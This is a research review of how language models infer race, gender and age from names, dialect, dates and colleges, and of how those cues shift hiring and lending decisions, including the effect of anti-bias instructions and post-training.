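Language models can infer personal attributes from a person's writing even when the name has been removed. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Beyond Memorization*. They asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including sex, age, location and income, but not race, from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with 85.5% of labels correct overall, 97.8% for sex, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. Many of the clues were incidental. For example, one commuter revealed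 their home city by complaining about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make mainly in Melbourne.

Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that removed the places, dates, ages, organisations and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best on plain statements. Accuracy fell by 41 points for attributes that the human readers had rated very easy to infer, but by only 8 points for those rated hardest, because the clues to those were in slang or context that the tool did not recognise.

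These scores overstate how exposed an ordinary writer is. The researchers did not know the true attributes of the people in their sample, so they labelled what they could infer from the profiles and scored the models only on labels they were at least "quite certain" of. That left 279 labels for sex and 120 for age, from 520 profiles. They had also chosen forums where people were likely to discuss such details. GPT-4's 97.8% therefore means that it nearly always agreed with a careful human reader who had found a clue.

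Later work that used self-reported facts found more modest accuracy. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 participants from 75 countries who had described themselves in a questionnaire. They gave each conversation to Kimi K2.6, a much newer model than GPT-4, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and asked it to choose the user's group for seven attributes. It answered for 7,481 conversations. The fair comparison is with a rule that always names the most common group, which needs no conversation. Measured by micro-averaged F1, which is roughly the percentage classified correctly, Kimi beat that rule on two of the seven attributes, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). It did worse than the rule on ethnicity (68.4 against 73.2)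 and age (50.5 against 52.8).

The two studies used different kinds of text as well as different models. A Reddit profile in the first had about 11 comments on average, often about the writer's own life, while a PRISM participant might spend one conversation arguing about abortion. Job applications fall somewhere between the two, because they contain many biographical facts but applicants choose those facts with an employer in mind. Tan and colleagues asked models to infer gender and ethnicity from résumés, so their study is a closer test for hiring.

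Some models name a person's race or gender when the text contains no evidence of either. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) took 212 neutral questions, such as how to improve a credit score, and asked 18 models who had written them. The prompt gave two options for each of five attributes: gender, race, income, education, and urban or rural home. "Unknown" was not an option, but models could decline to choose. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 almost always chose an option, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The choices leaned heavily towards male, white, urban, well-off and well educated. For a question about going on a cruise, one model answered "female" on the grounds that women plan ahead for leisure, and "white" on the grounds that more white people take cruises.

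These questions have no correct answers, so Panda and colleagues measured how often the models guessed rather than how accurately. When they added "Unknown" as an answer and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, guesses about gender and race nearly disappeared, though some about education remained. The skew towards white and male resembles Kimi's errors on PRISM, where it guessed "male", "native speaker" and "18–34 years old" too often. With little evidence, models tend to guess whichever group they treat as the default.

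### Age

Age is probably the easiest attribute to infer from an ordinary résumé, because of dates such as Washington's 1994 degree, but it has the least evidence on accuracy. There seems to be no published measurement of how accurately language models estimate applicants' ages from graduation years. The closest material only illustrates how age can be inferred. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a writer who remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games, which suggests they are now about 28 to 33. *GraphProfiler* (2026) includes a prompt that allows age to be inferred from school and career timelines, children's ages and retirement. Assuming that people graduate at 22 will also produce some wrong estimates, such as making someone who took a first degree at 40 appear 18 years younger than they are.

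The closest evidence on career length as a cue to age concerns seniority. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that language models can classify a candidate's seniority from a résumé, even when the candidate overstates their experience. Seniority usually rises with age, but a 50-year-old who has just changed profession may be junior.

First names hint at age because naming fashions change. An American named Deborah or Linda is probably older than one named Aiden or Chloe, and the US Social Security Administration publishes counts of baby names by year of birth. Language models are poor at estimating age from names. When AlNuaimi and colleagues asked for birth dates from full names, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was wrong by 15.0 years on average. Answering "1970" for everyone would have given an average error of 16.2 years. Most models underestimated people's ages, often by more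 than a decade, and favoured round birth years such as 1990.

A model may associate names with generations even if it can't infer a birth year from them. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small open models complete sentences such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday" with one of two names. In some cases, one name was popular in the 1980s and the other in the 2010s. Four of the five models leaned towards the older name overall. Bhetwal and colleagues count this as bias, but the older name is the better answer for many of the sentences. Someone saving for retirement, for example, is more likely to have a name that was popular in the 1980s. The result shows that the models had learned some connection between names and age, but not how precise that connection is.

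Writing style is the least reliable of these cues, at least when a writer does not match the stereotype. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to the students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old had joked about hockey tickets. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly, but Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 matched only 35%, 25% and 23%, compared with 33% for random guessing. DeepSeek attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 90% of trials. When asked to estimate the teenager's age without the three options, even Fable 5 came within three years, or gave a range that included the correct age, only 26% of the time. Three answers chosen because they defy expectations can't establish a general error rate, but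 they do show that some current models treat formality as a sign of age.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong inference

If a screening model penalises a group, it penalises everyone it classifies as a member, correctly or not. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are Black, and that the model recognises 80 of them but also classifies 5% of the other 900 as Black. If it deducted ten points from everyone it classified as Black, it would penalise 125 people, more than a third of whom (45) are not Black, and leave the scores of 20 Black applicants unchanged.

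Such errors also make the discrimination harder to see. In this example, Black applicants lose eight points on average and everyone else loses half a point. An auditor who compared average scores by applicants' true race would find a gap of 7.5 points, although the model deducts ten from everyone it classifies as Black. A paired test using names that the model always classifies correctly would show the full ten-point deduction, but would overstate the effect on Black applicants with less distinctive names.

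An employer could not use a model's stated confidence to filter out wrong guesses. In Lee's experiment, for five of the six models, stated confidence either had no relation to accuracy or was higher when the model was wrong. The three weakest models had an average stated confidence of 73% to 88%.

### Answering when asked and inferring unasked

Gemini scored 83.8% when the prompt listed racial categories and asked it to choose one. Hiring prompts don't ask for race, so this score doesn't show whether Gemini would infer an applicant's race without being asked.

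A model may infer a user's race, gender or age even if it declines to state it. GPT-5's refusals in the *DAIQ* experiment may reflect training in what to write, and associations with gender can still influence a model's other output when it declines to name a person's gender. Panda and colleagues tested for this influence by asking three models the same questions with no gender stated, then with the user's gender given as male or female. The neutral answers were slightly closer to the answers for the gender the model had guessed when asked. This is consistent with the models inferring gender unprompted, but the topic of the question could also explain it. A question about nursing may lead a model to guess "female" when asked, and may also get much the same answer for a woman as for an unspecified user, even if the model inferred nothing in the neutral case.

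Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained linear probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. These probes are simple classifiers that try to predict the user's group from the model's activations. In some of the later layers, they did slightly better than the baselines. Their best scores were around 40 out of 100 for distinguishing all the groups and around 70 for distinguishing two equally common groups.

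They then tested whether users' demographic groups affected the models' advice. They appended 50 questions in each of five areas (salary, benefits, medical care, law and politics) to each PRISM conversation and to 26,521 conversations from a second collection, and put these to Gemma, Llama and Qwen3.6 27B. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

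The topic of the conversation predicted those differences better than the user's demographics did. Discussing luxury travel raised the salary Llama recommended, while discussing tight budgets or job hunting lowered it. Gemma's recommendations differed by about $1,500 on average between two users who had discussed the same topic, and by about $1,680 between two who had discussed different topics. Whether the two users belonged to the same demographic group changed either figure by $25 or less.

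Group differences can still affect the advice through the topics people discuss. Younger participants talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Including topics in the statistical model reduced the influence of the demographic variables by about 15%, so topics account for only part of the pattern. Telling the models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics made a difference only for the political questions. That is less surprising if the models were mostly responding to the topic, which the instruction did not mention.

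A hiring model could likewise score older applicants lower without inferring anyone's age, by reacting to something older applicants mention more often. Asking the model how old the applicants are would not reveal this problem, because it could answer wrongly and still score older applicants lower.

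## Do names, dialect and location change the decision?

A paired test measures a model's decision directly, so it doesn't depend on the model's answers to questions about an applicant. Researchers have changed names, graduation years, dialects and colleges in otherwise identical files, usually with a prompt that asks for a rating or a decision without telling the model to ignore race, gender or age. Each of these cues changes some decisions, but the direction varies. Most recent chat models treat distinctively Black names the same as white ones or slightly better, yet they rate a message much lower when it is written in African American English.

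### The first audits of names

An employer can use a language model to search résumés. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. A program then ranks résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models built on the open model Mistral-7B. They collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put one of 120 names at the top of each résumé. The first name signalled a Black or white man or woman, and the surname was always Williams, because people with that surname are about equally likely to be Black or white. They then tested whether the groups appeared equally often among the résumés closest to the job descriptions.

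White names had a significant advantage over Black names in 85.1% of the tests, while female names had a significant advantage over male names in only 11.1%. Black men fared worst, and in some comparisons every test favoured the other group over them. These figures are shares of tests, so they measure how consistent the preference was across models and occupations, not how many places on a shortlist a Black applicant would lose.

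Part of the preference may be for common names. Wilson and Caliskan compared the Black names with two sets of white names. One set was as frequent in written text as the Black names, and the other was more frequent, in proportion to the larger white population. The choice of set could change whether white or Black names were favored in most tests. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by up to 22.2%.

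An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked models to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of an application, and measured how likely the email was to be an acceptance. In many settings the models accepted white applicants more often than Hispanic ones. Masculine white names had the highest acceptance rate overall and masculine Hispanic names the lowest, but the order of the groups changed with the wording of the prompt.

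In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) found the opposite preference in real applications. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 with both a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. They changed the name, title and pronouns, randomly assigned one of three similar Texas universities, and deleted details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Eight chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then summarised each candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

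Across these models, women scored moderately higher than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than white ones, although the differences were smaller for Mistral's models. When asked for each applicant's race and gender, the models usually gave the intended group more than 90% of the time.

GPT-3.5 still gave higher scores to women and minorities when Gaebler and colleagues replaced the school district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia. They made the change because the original district's diversity might have led a model to rate Black teachers as a better fit. The pattern also persisted when they reworded the prompt four times and when they left out the interviews.

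The real applicants' scores show why the pairs were necessary. GPT-3.5 gave a 5 to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to white applicants, but it gave at least a 4 more often to white applicants. Both differences were imprecisely estimated and could have reflected the applicants' qualifications.

### Names across model generations

Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, using 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The prompt told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. In addition to the 24,024 pairs that differed by race, they made 48,048 pairs of one male and one female name for each of 13 models. In the table, a positive gap means more yeses for white or male names, and a negative gap means more for Black or female names. Gaps in brackets are not statistically significant.

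| Model | Year | "Yes" rate in race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
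| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it.)

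Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations, but only one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, represents the older generation. Its race gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers in a field experiment at 108 large companies. Because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of files, the gap looks larger when measured by rejections. It rejected files with Black names over a quarter more often than files with white names.

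Most of the newer gaps are small. The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap is the largest in the table. With a yes rate of 25%, this means roughly 28% of women and 22% of men got an interview.

A gap near zero can hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two names in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7% of them. It favored the white name in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black name in 1,421, so race had almost no net effect. Comparing two white names would help show how much of this is ordinary sensitivity to wording. This model's results also need some caution because it answered yes to 13% of files in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same.

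Race and gender can also interact. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews earlier audits, including a large experiment by An, Huang and colleagues (2025) in which several models scored female names higher but Black male names lower. Results may also differ between countries. The review covers research on India, where Zaveri and Shah found that models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often, while Rao and colleagues found no significant effect of caste, gender or regional names in interview transcripts.

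A model can also favour people with a particular name when asked about hiring, yet rate them lower on a specific trait. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put names into 211 short biographies and had 19 models answer 39 yes-or-no questions about each person. All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. For Arab names the advantage was 7.6 points. But 18 of the 19 models called people with Black names self-disciplined less often, by 6.0 points on average. This difference was significant in only seven models. An employer who asks a model to score applicants on "discipline" could therefore disadvantage the same people who would benefit from a direct question about hiring.

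### Graduation years and assumed age

The penalty for age is more consistent than the penalty for race or gender. Bone and colleagues had ten open chat models choose between two applicants for a vacancy, across 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's name and graduation year, and the year implied an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. All ten models chose this applicant less often when the year implied the older range, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

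Applying somewhere that uses a different model would not always help, because at least nine of the ten models chose the applicant less than half the time in 20.1% of the versions with an older applicant, compared with 14.5% of those with a younger one.

The researchers changed the graduation year but not the rest of the career, so an older applicant had taken more years to reach the same position. A model may have penalised this slow progress rather than age. The experiment does show how a model treats someone who graduated long ago and has an ordinary record, but a typical 54-year-old would have more experience to list.

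Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, also let experience vary by asking GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They used 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the résumés with female names described people who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience than those with male names. US census data show no clear difference in age between men and women in the workforce, so the model had added a stereotype that was not in the prompt.

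The same model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and older men scored highest, although young women scored above young men. Scores rose by only about 0.04 points per year of age after the researchers accounted for occupation and name.

This second step was not a paired test, because the résumés differed in content as well as name. A higher score for an older man might be a reasonable response to the longer career that the model had invented for him. That would explain why age appears to help here but hurt in Bone and colleagues' experiment, where older applicants had no extra experience. The clearer risk is to people who use the model to write or fill out their own résumés, since it could give a woman a weaker draft before any employer reads it.

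### Dialect

People respond to dialect even when they can't see the speaker. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which one person called the same landlords in Standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly white areas, the caller got far fewer appointments when speaking African American English or Chicano English than when speaking Standard American English.

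Sociolinguists call this approach the matched guise technique, because listeners judge matched speech in different "guises". Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it to language models as matched guise probing. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take pairs of texts with the same meaning. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version begins with "I am so happy". They had 2,019 such pairs.
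2. They insert each text into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be". The prompt never mentions race.
3. They read off the probability that the model gives to a possible next word, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
4. They compare the probabilities for the two versions, then average over all the pairs and several prompts.

If $a_i$ is a tweet in African American English, $s_i$ is its standard version and $v$ is the prompt around it, the score for a word $x$ over $n$ pairs is:

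$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(x\mid v(a_i))}{P(x\mid v(s_i))}$$

A positive score means the model associates the word more with African American English. If "lazy" has a 3% chance of coming next after a tweet in African American English and a 2% chance after its standard version, that pair contributes $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, to the score.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The words GPT-4 associated most with speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Testing the model only by naming the group would therefore have missed the negative associations.

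The researchers then tested decisions instead of adjectives. Across 84 occupations, the average score was −0.046, so the models were slightly less likely to match speakers of African American English with a job. They associated the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for the standard version. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for the standard version.

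The prompt gives the model only a tweet to judge from, whereas a court would have a full case file. So the experiment is better evidence that dialect influences the models' output than of how large the effect would be with a full file. The results were similar when the researchers used unrelated tweets from the two groups. This is closer to real screening, because applicants write about different things.

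Törnberg's study shows that the problem persists in newer models. The same 19 models read 35 pairs of short texts, with each pair expressing the same content in the two dialects. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, in how often the models answered yes.

| Question | African American English minus standard | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text have a professional tone? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
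| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The first question is partly about formality, and a model might reasonably judge either dialect better suited to a particular workplace. The question about hireability is closer to the decision an employer makes. On that question, the dialect lost a writer about ten times as many points as a Black name gained in Törnberg's biographies.

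The 30.5 points are probably near the upper end of what an applicant would face. Only 15 of the pairs were personal introductions, and Törnberg wrote many dialect features into them. Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more such features produced stronger stereotypes, although each of the eight features they tested had an effect on its own. Many job applicants also write their résumés in standard English. The risk is greater where a model reads interview transcripts, social media posts or a conversation with a prospective tenant.

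### Colleges and neighbourhoods

An applicant's college can signal race in a loan application, as it can in a résumé. Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, created 197 fictional mortgage applicants with finances like those of real applicants. They asked five open models what interest rate to offer each applicant, first as a Black borrower and then as a white one. In a second version, they removed the stated race and gave the applicant a degree from either Howard University or Brigham Young University, a mostly white university where nearly all students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

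The prompts also varied in how much other information they included. The short prompt gave only a credit score, while the full one added income, loan size, existing debts and the loan's size relative to the home's value. The table shows how much more the Black applicant or Howard graduate paid on average, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Model | Race stated, short prompt | Race stated, full prompt | College only, short prompt | College only, full prompt |
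|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 27 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | −13 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 24 | 12 |

With the full prompt, every model gave the Howard graduate a higher interest rate on average. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 16 basis points, or about $456 in interest in the first year on the average loan of $285,000. In three of the five models, the gap exceeded the 6.5 basis points that Popick (2022) found between Black and white borrowers in real mortgages after accounting for their finances.

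Indicating race through a college instead of stating it usually reduced the gap, as expected if college is a weaker signal of race. But with the short prompt, Mistral and Command R+ showed a larger gap for college than for stated race. With the full prompt, Command R changed its rate for 51% of applicants when the college changed, but for only 35% when the stated race changed. Later training may have taught these models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, or they may have been reacting to some other difference between the two universities, such as religion, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

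Tests that change only an applicant's postcode are hard to find, even though postcodes are the standard example of a proxy. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) instead tests whether stating a home-seeker's race in the prompt leads models to recommend neighbourhoods with more residents of that race. The test, which covers New York, Houston, Chicago and Los Angeles, can reveal racial steering, in which an agent guides customers towards areas based on race, but it can't show how a model would treat a tenant or borrower who already lives in one of those areas.

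A neighbourhood may also change how much other cues matter. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* reports an experiment with human landlords in Toronto, in which Black applicants received a positive response nearly 12 percentage points less often than white applicants. The difference was greatest in affluent neighbourhoods. A test of a rental screening model could miss such a pattern if it placed every flat in the same area.

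### Why the direction differs

Date alone does not explain why some studies found a preference for white names and others for Black names. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities, while Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male names. The two teams may have used different versions, since Gaebler's was from January 2024 and Gao's team date theirs to May 2023. The tasks also differed, with one team asking for a summary and several ratings and the other for a single word.

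The type of model may explain more. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models were trained to represent matching texts similarly, which does not require training on how to treat job applicants. Developers give chat models further training, called post-training or alignment, so that they follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Two of Gaebler and colleagues' chat models also came from Mistral, and they slightly favoured minority applicants. This evidence is only suggestive because the two studies used different tasks.

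A better test compares the same model before and after post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) did this for ten pairs of models, as part of a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. Each model chose between two applicants whose files explicitly stated their race and gender. When the applicants were equally qualified, the average effects in the post-trained models correspond to choosing a woman over a man about 53% of the time and a Black applicant over a white one about 52% of the time. Post-training had increased both advantages roughly fivefold.

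The fivefold increase overstates how much more race and gender came to matter compared with everything else, because much of it reflects the models responding more to the whole file. Before post-training, qualifications also had little effect on the models' decisions. Post-training multiplied the weight of each qualification by 3.4 to 4.5, so the weight of race and gender grew by only about 10% to 50% relative to qualifications.

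Bone and colleagues found a less general effect when they used names instead of stating race. Post-training raised the selection of Black applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points on average, but two models accounted for nearly all of the increase. Gemma 3 went from a gap of 7.1 points against Black applicants to almost none, and Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour. Selection of older applicants fell more consistently, in eight of the ten models. Post-training can therefore change the direction of a bias, but its effect differs between models and attributes.

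Törnberg suggests that developers correct the biases that are easiest to notice. Anyone can compare the scores for Lakisha and Emily, but fewer people would think to test a dialect. This would explain why post-training might overcorrect for names and leave dialect alone. Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had learned from human feedback, offers some support. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the adjectives for speakers of the dialect did not change significantly from about −1.1.

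Wang and colleagues found that the safety examples in Olmo 3's published training data discussed the treatment of disabled people less often than that of women or Black people, and argued for their equality less often too. On average, post-trained models also penalised disabled applicants but not women or Black applicants. This fits the idea that models learn which groups to favour from such examples, but three groups and one set of training data are too few to establish it. Researchers could test it directly by adding or removing examples and retraining the model.

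The direction of bias can change with the task, even within a single model. Cook and Kazinnik found that when the credit score was low and the prompt was short, Mistral charged Black applicants higher interest rates but was more confident about approving their loans. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may also get a different result from one who asks it to score them separately. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested both methods with tweets that had the same meaning in two dialects, and found more bias when the model saw them together.

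The prompt sometimes matters too. When Cook and Kazinnik told Mistral that it was a white loan officer, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white ones, but when they told it that it was a Black loan officer, it charged them 37 less. Gaebler and colleagues found that rewording the prompt made little difference. The results may differ because rewording a job description is a much smaller change than giving the decision-maker a new racial identity.

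When a model chooses between two applicants, it may also prefer whichever comes first. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) in which ties and preferences for a position in the list were as large as the demographic effects. Bone and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting each pair in both orders. Unless researchers do this or randomise the order, they could mistake a preference for the first applicant for a preference for a group.

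These explanations are compatible, and no study has varied them all at once. The evidence is strongest for post-training and for the type of cue. Post-training changed the race gap in some models even though the files stayed the same. The type of cue also changed the result, since all 19 models Törnberg tested favoured Black names for hiring but penalised African American English.

### Race or class

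Names and dialects can signal social class as well as race, and a model may respond to either. Törnberg found that 18 of 19 models were more likely to describe people with Hispanic names as poor, by an average of 2.2 percentage points. A model could therefore penalize a name because it associates that name with poverty or less education.

Bone and colleagues reply that they used hundreds of names for each group, so a confounding association would have to apply to many different names. This addresses the peculiarities of individual names but not the concern about class, which is that distinctively Black names as a group suggest a poorer background than distinctively white ones. Averaging over more names would leave that difference in place.

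A better answer to the objection is that many models in the newer results favour Black applicants. An assumption that these applicants are poorer would probably lower their scores, so it can't easily explain the preference. If models do make that assumption, it may hide part of a larger preference based on race. Wang and colleagues' experiment also found an advantage for Black applicants, and it didn't use names, though a model could still associate the stated race with class. The objection is stronger against the older results, in which Black names did worse.

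Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the stereotypes about speakers of African American English came from a bias against all dialects or against any departure from standard English. They tried other dialects, including Appalachian English, which is spoken mainly by white people in a region known for poverty, and texts with errors that did not belong to a dialect. Neither explanation could adequately account for the stereotypes, which is good evidence of a response specific to African American English, though it doesn't rule out class as part of the effect. Törnberg's experiment compared only African American English with the standard dialect, so some of its larger gaps may reflect a general bias against informal writing.

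In lending, stating an applicant's finances can show whether a model was using a cue to guess at them. When Cook and Kazinnik added income and debts, the college gap fell from 42 basis points to 4 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 1 for Mistral. Those two models may have been treating the college largely as a clue to wealth. That explanation doesn't fit Llama 3.1 70B, whose gap rose from 1 to 16. A similar test in hiring could vary race and class separately by giving applicants of each race names that are common among richer or poorer families.

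## What happens when models are instructed to ignore the attribute

Adding an anti-bias instruction to the prompt is easy and often narrows the gaps that paired tests find. In short prompts, the gap between groups can fall close to zero, but it can return when the prompt describes a real company or a selective job. Even when the instruction closes the gap, it may move the model's answers further from those it gives when the attribute is hidden.

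### Early evidence that instructions work

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model write 70 scenarios that each required a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to offer them a job or approve their mortgage or rental application. They filled in each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, and gave the resulting 9,450 prompts to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. A second version used names to indicate race and gender but still gave age as a number.

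Without an anti-bias instruction, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. Its preferences based on race and non-binary gender were smaller when it had to infer these attributes from names. This may be partly because some of the names were weak signals. Human raters linked only 58% of the Black names to the intended race.

Tamkin and colleagues then added instructions to the end of the prompt. In one, they told the model that a "technical quirk" had revealed the full profile, that the law did not allow the use of protected characteristics, and that "the decision must be made as though no protected characteristics had been revealed." In another, they warned of legal consequences and told the model not to discriminate in either direction. With either instruction, the average difference between groups fell to about 0.15 logits, enough to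 turn a 50% chance of a "yes" into 54%.

A model that answered "yes" for everyone would also have no gap, so the researchers checked how much the instructions changed its other judgements. The answers with and without these two instructions had a correlation of about 0.92. This suggests that the other judgements changed little, but a correlation stays perfect if every answer moves up by the same amount. The answers without the instructions also came from Claude when it could see race, gender and age, so the correlation does not show that the instructed model decided as if it could not see them.

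The prompts also had flaws. Christian and Mazor, who later reused the scenarios, rejected five of the 70, including one in which "yes" meant suspending the person's account. They also found that the wording varied with the attributes. In a scenario about joining the army, the text called a white 60-year-old "elderly" if female, "old" if male and "young" if non-binary. Claude may therefore have responded to such adjectives as well as to the attributes.

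In lending, an instruction also reduced gaps that disadvantaged Black applicants. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) varied the stated race and credit score on real mortgage applications. At average credit scores, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for otherwise identical white applicants, and recommended interest rates 35 basis points higher. At low credit scores, the gaps were 13.3 percentage points and 47 basis points.

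When the researchers told the model to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared across the range of credit scores. News From The States reported that this instruction left virtually no discrepancies. But in the August 2025 version of the paper, the average interest rate gap only fell from 35 basis points to 14, still more than twice the gap that Popick found in real mortgages. The interest rate gap may have persisted because a preference too weak to turn an approval into a rejection can still change the rate.

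*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) found no significant race or gender gap when GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Claude judged whether résumés suited a job category, even without an instruction to ignore those attributes. Because there was no gap for an instruction to remove, the paper provides weaker support than Karvonen and Marks suggest when they cite it as evidence that simple instructions remove race and gender bias.

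In their results, an instruction did work for a different attribute, pregnancy. Claude's acceptance rate for suitable IT résumés was 28 percentage points lower when the applicant mentioned being pregnant. A statement in the prompt that the firm was an Equal Opportunity Employer cut this gap to 2 points. But the same statement left a gap of about 48 points between applicants who mentioned volunteering for the Democratic Party and those who mentioned the Republican Party. This may be because American employers' statements of this kind usually cover sex and pregnancy but not party politics.

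### Adding a company and a selective job

Karvonen and Marks tested whether instructions still work in prompts closer to those an employer might write. They used IT résumés from the collection Veldanda and colleagues used, with names that suggested the applicant was a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of the four anti-bias instructions, and the main results average over all four. With short prompts, the average race gap was 2 percentage points or less for every model. Gender gaps were also small for most models, but GPT-4o accepted women about 4 points more often than men.

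The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the race gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2% to 11%. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6% to 9%. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and also favoured women over men, generally by less.

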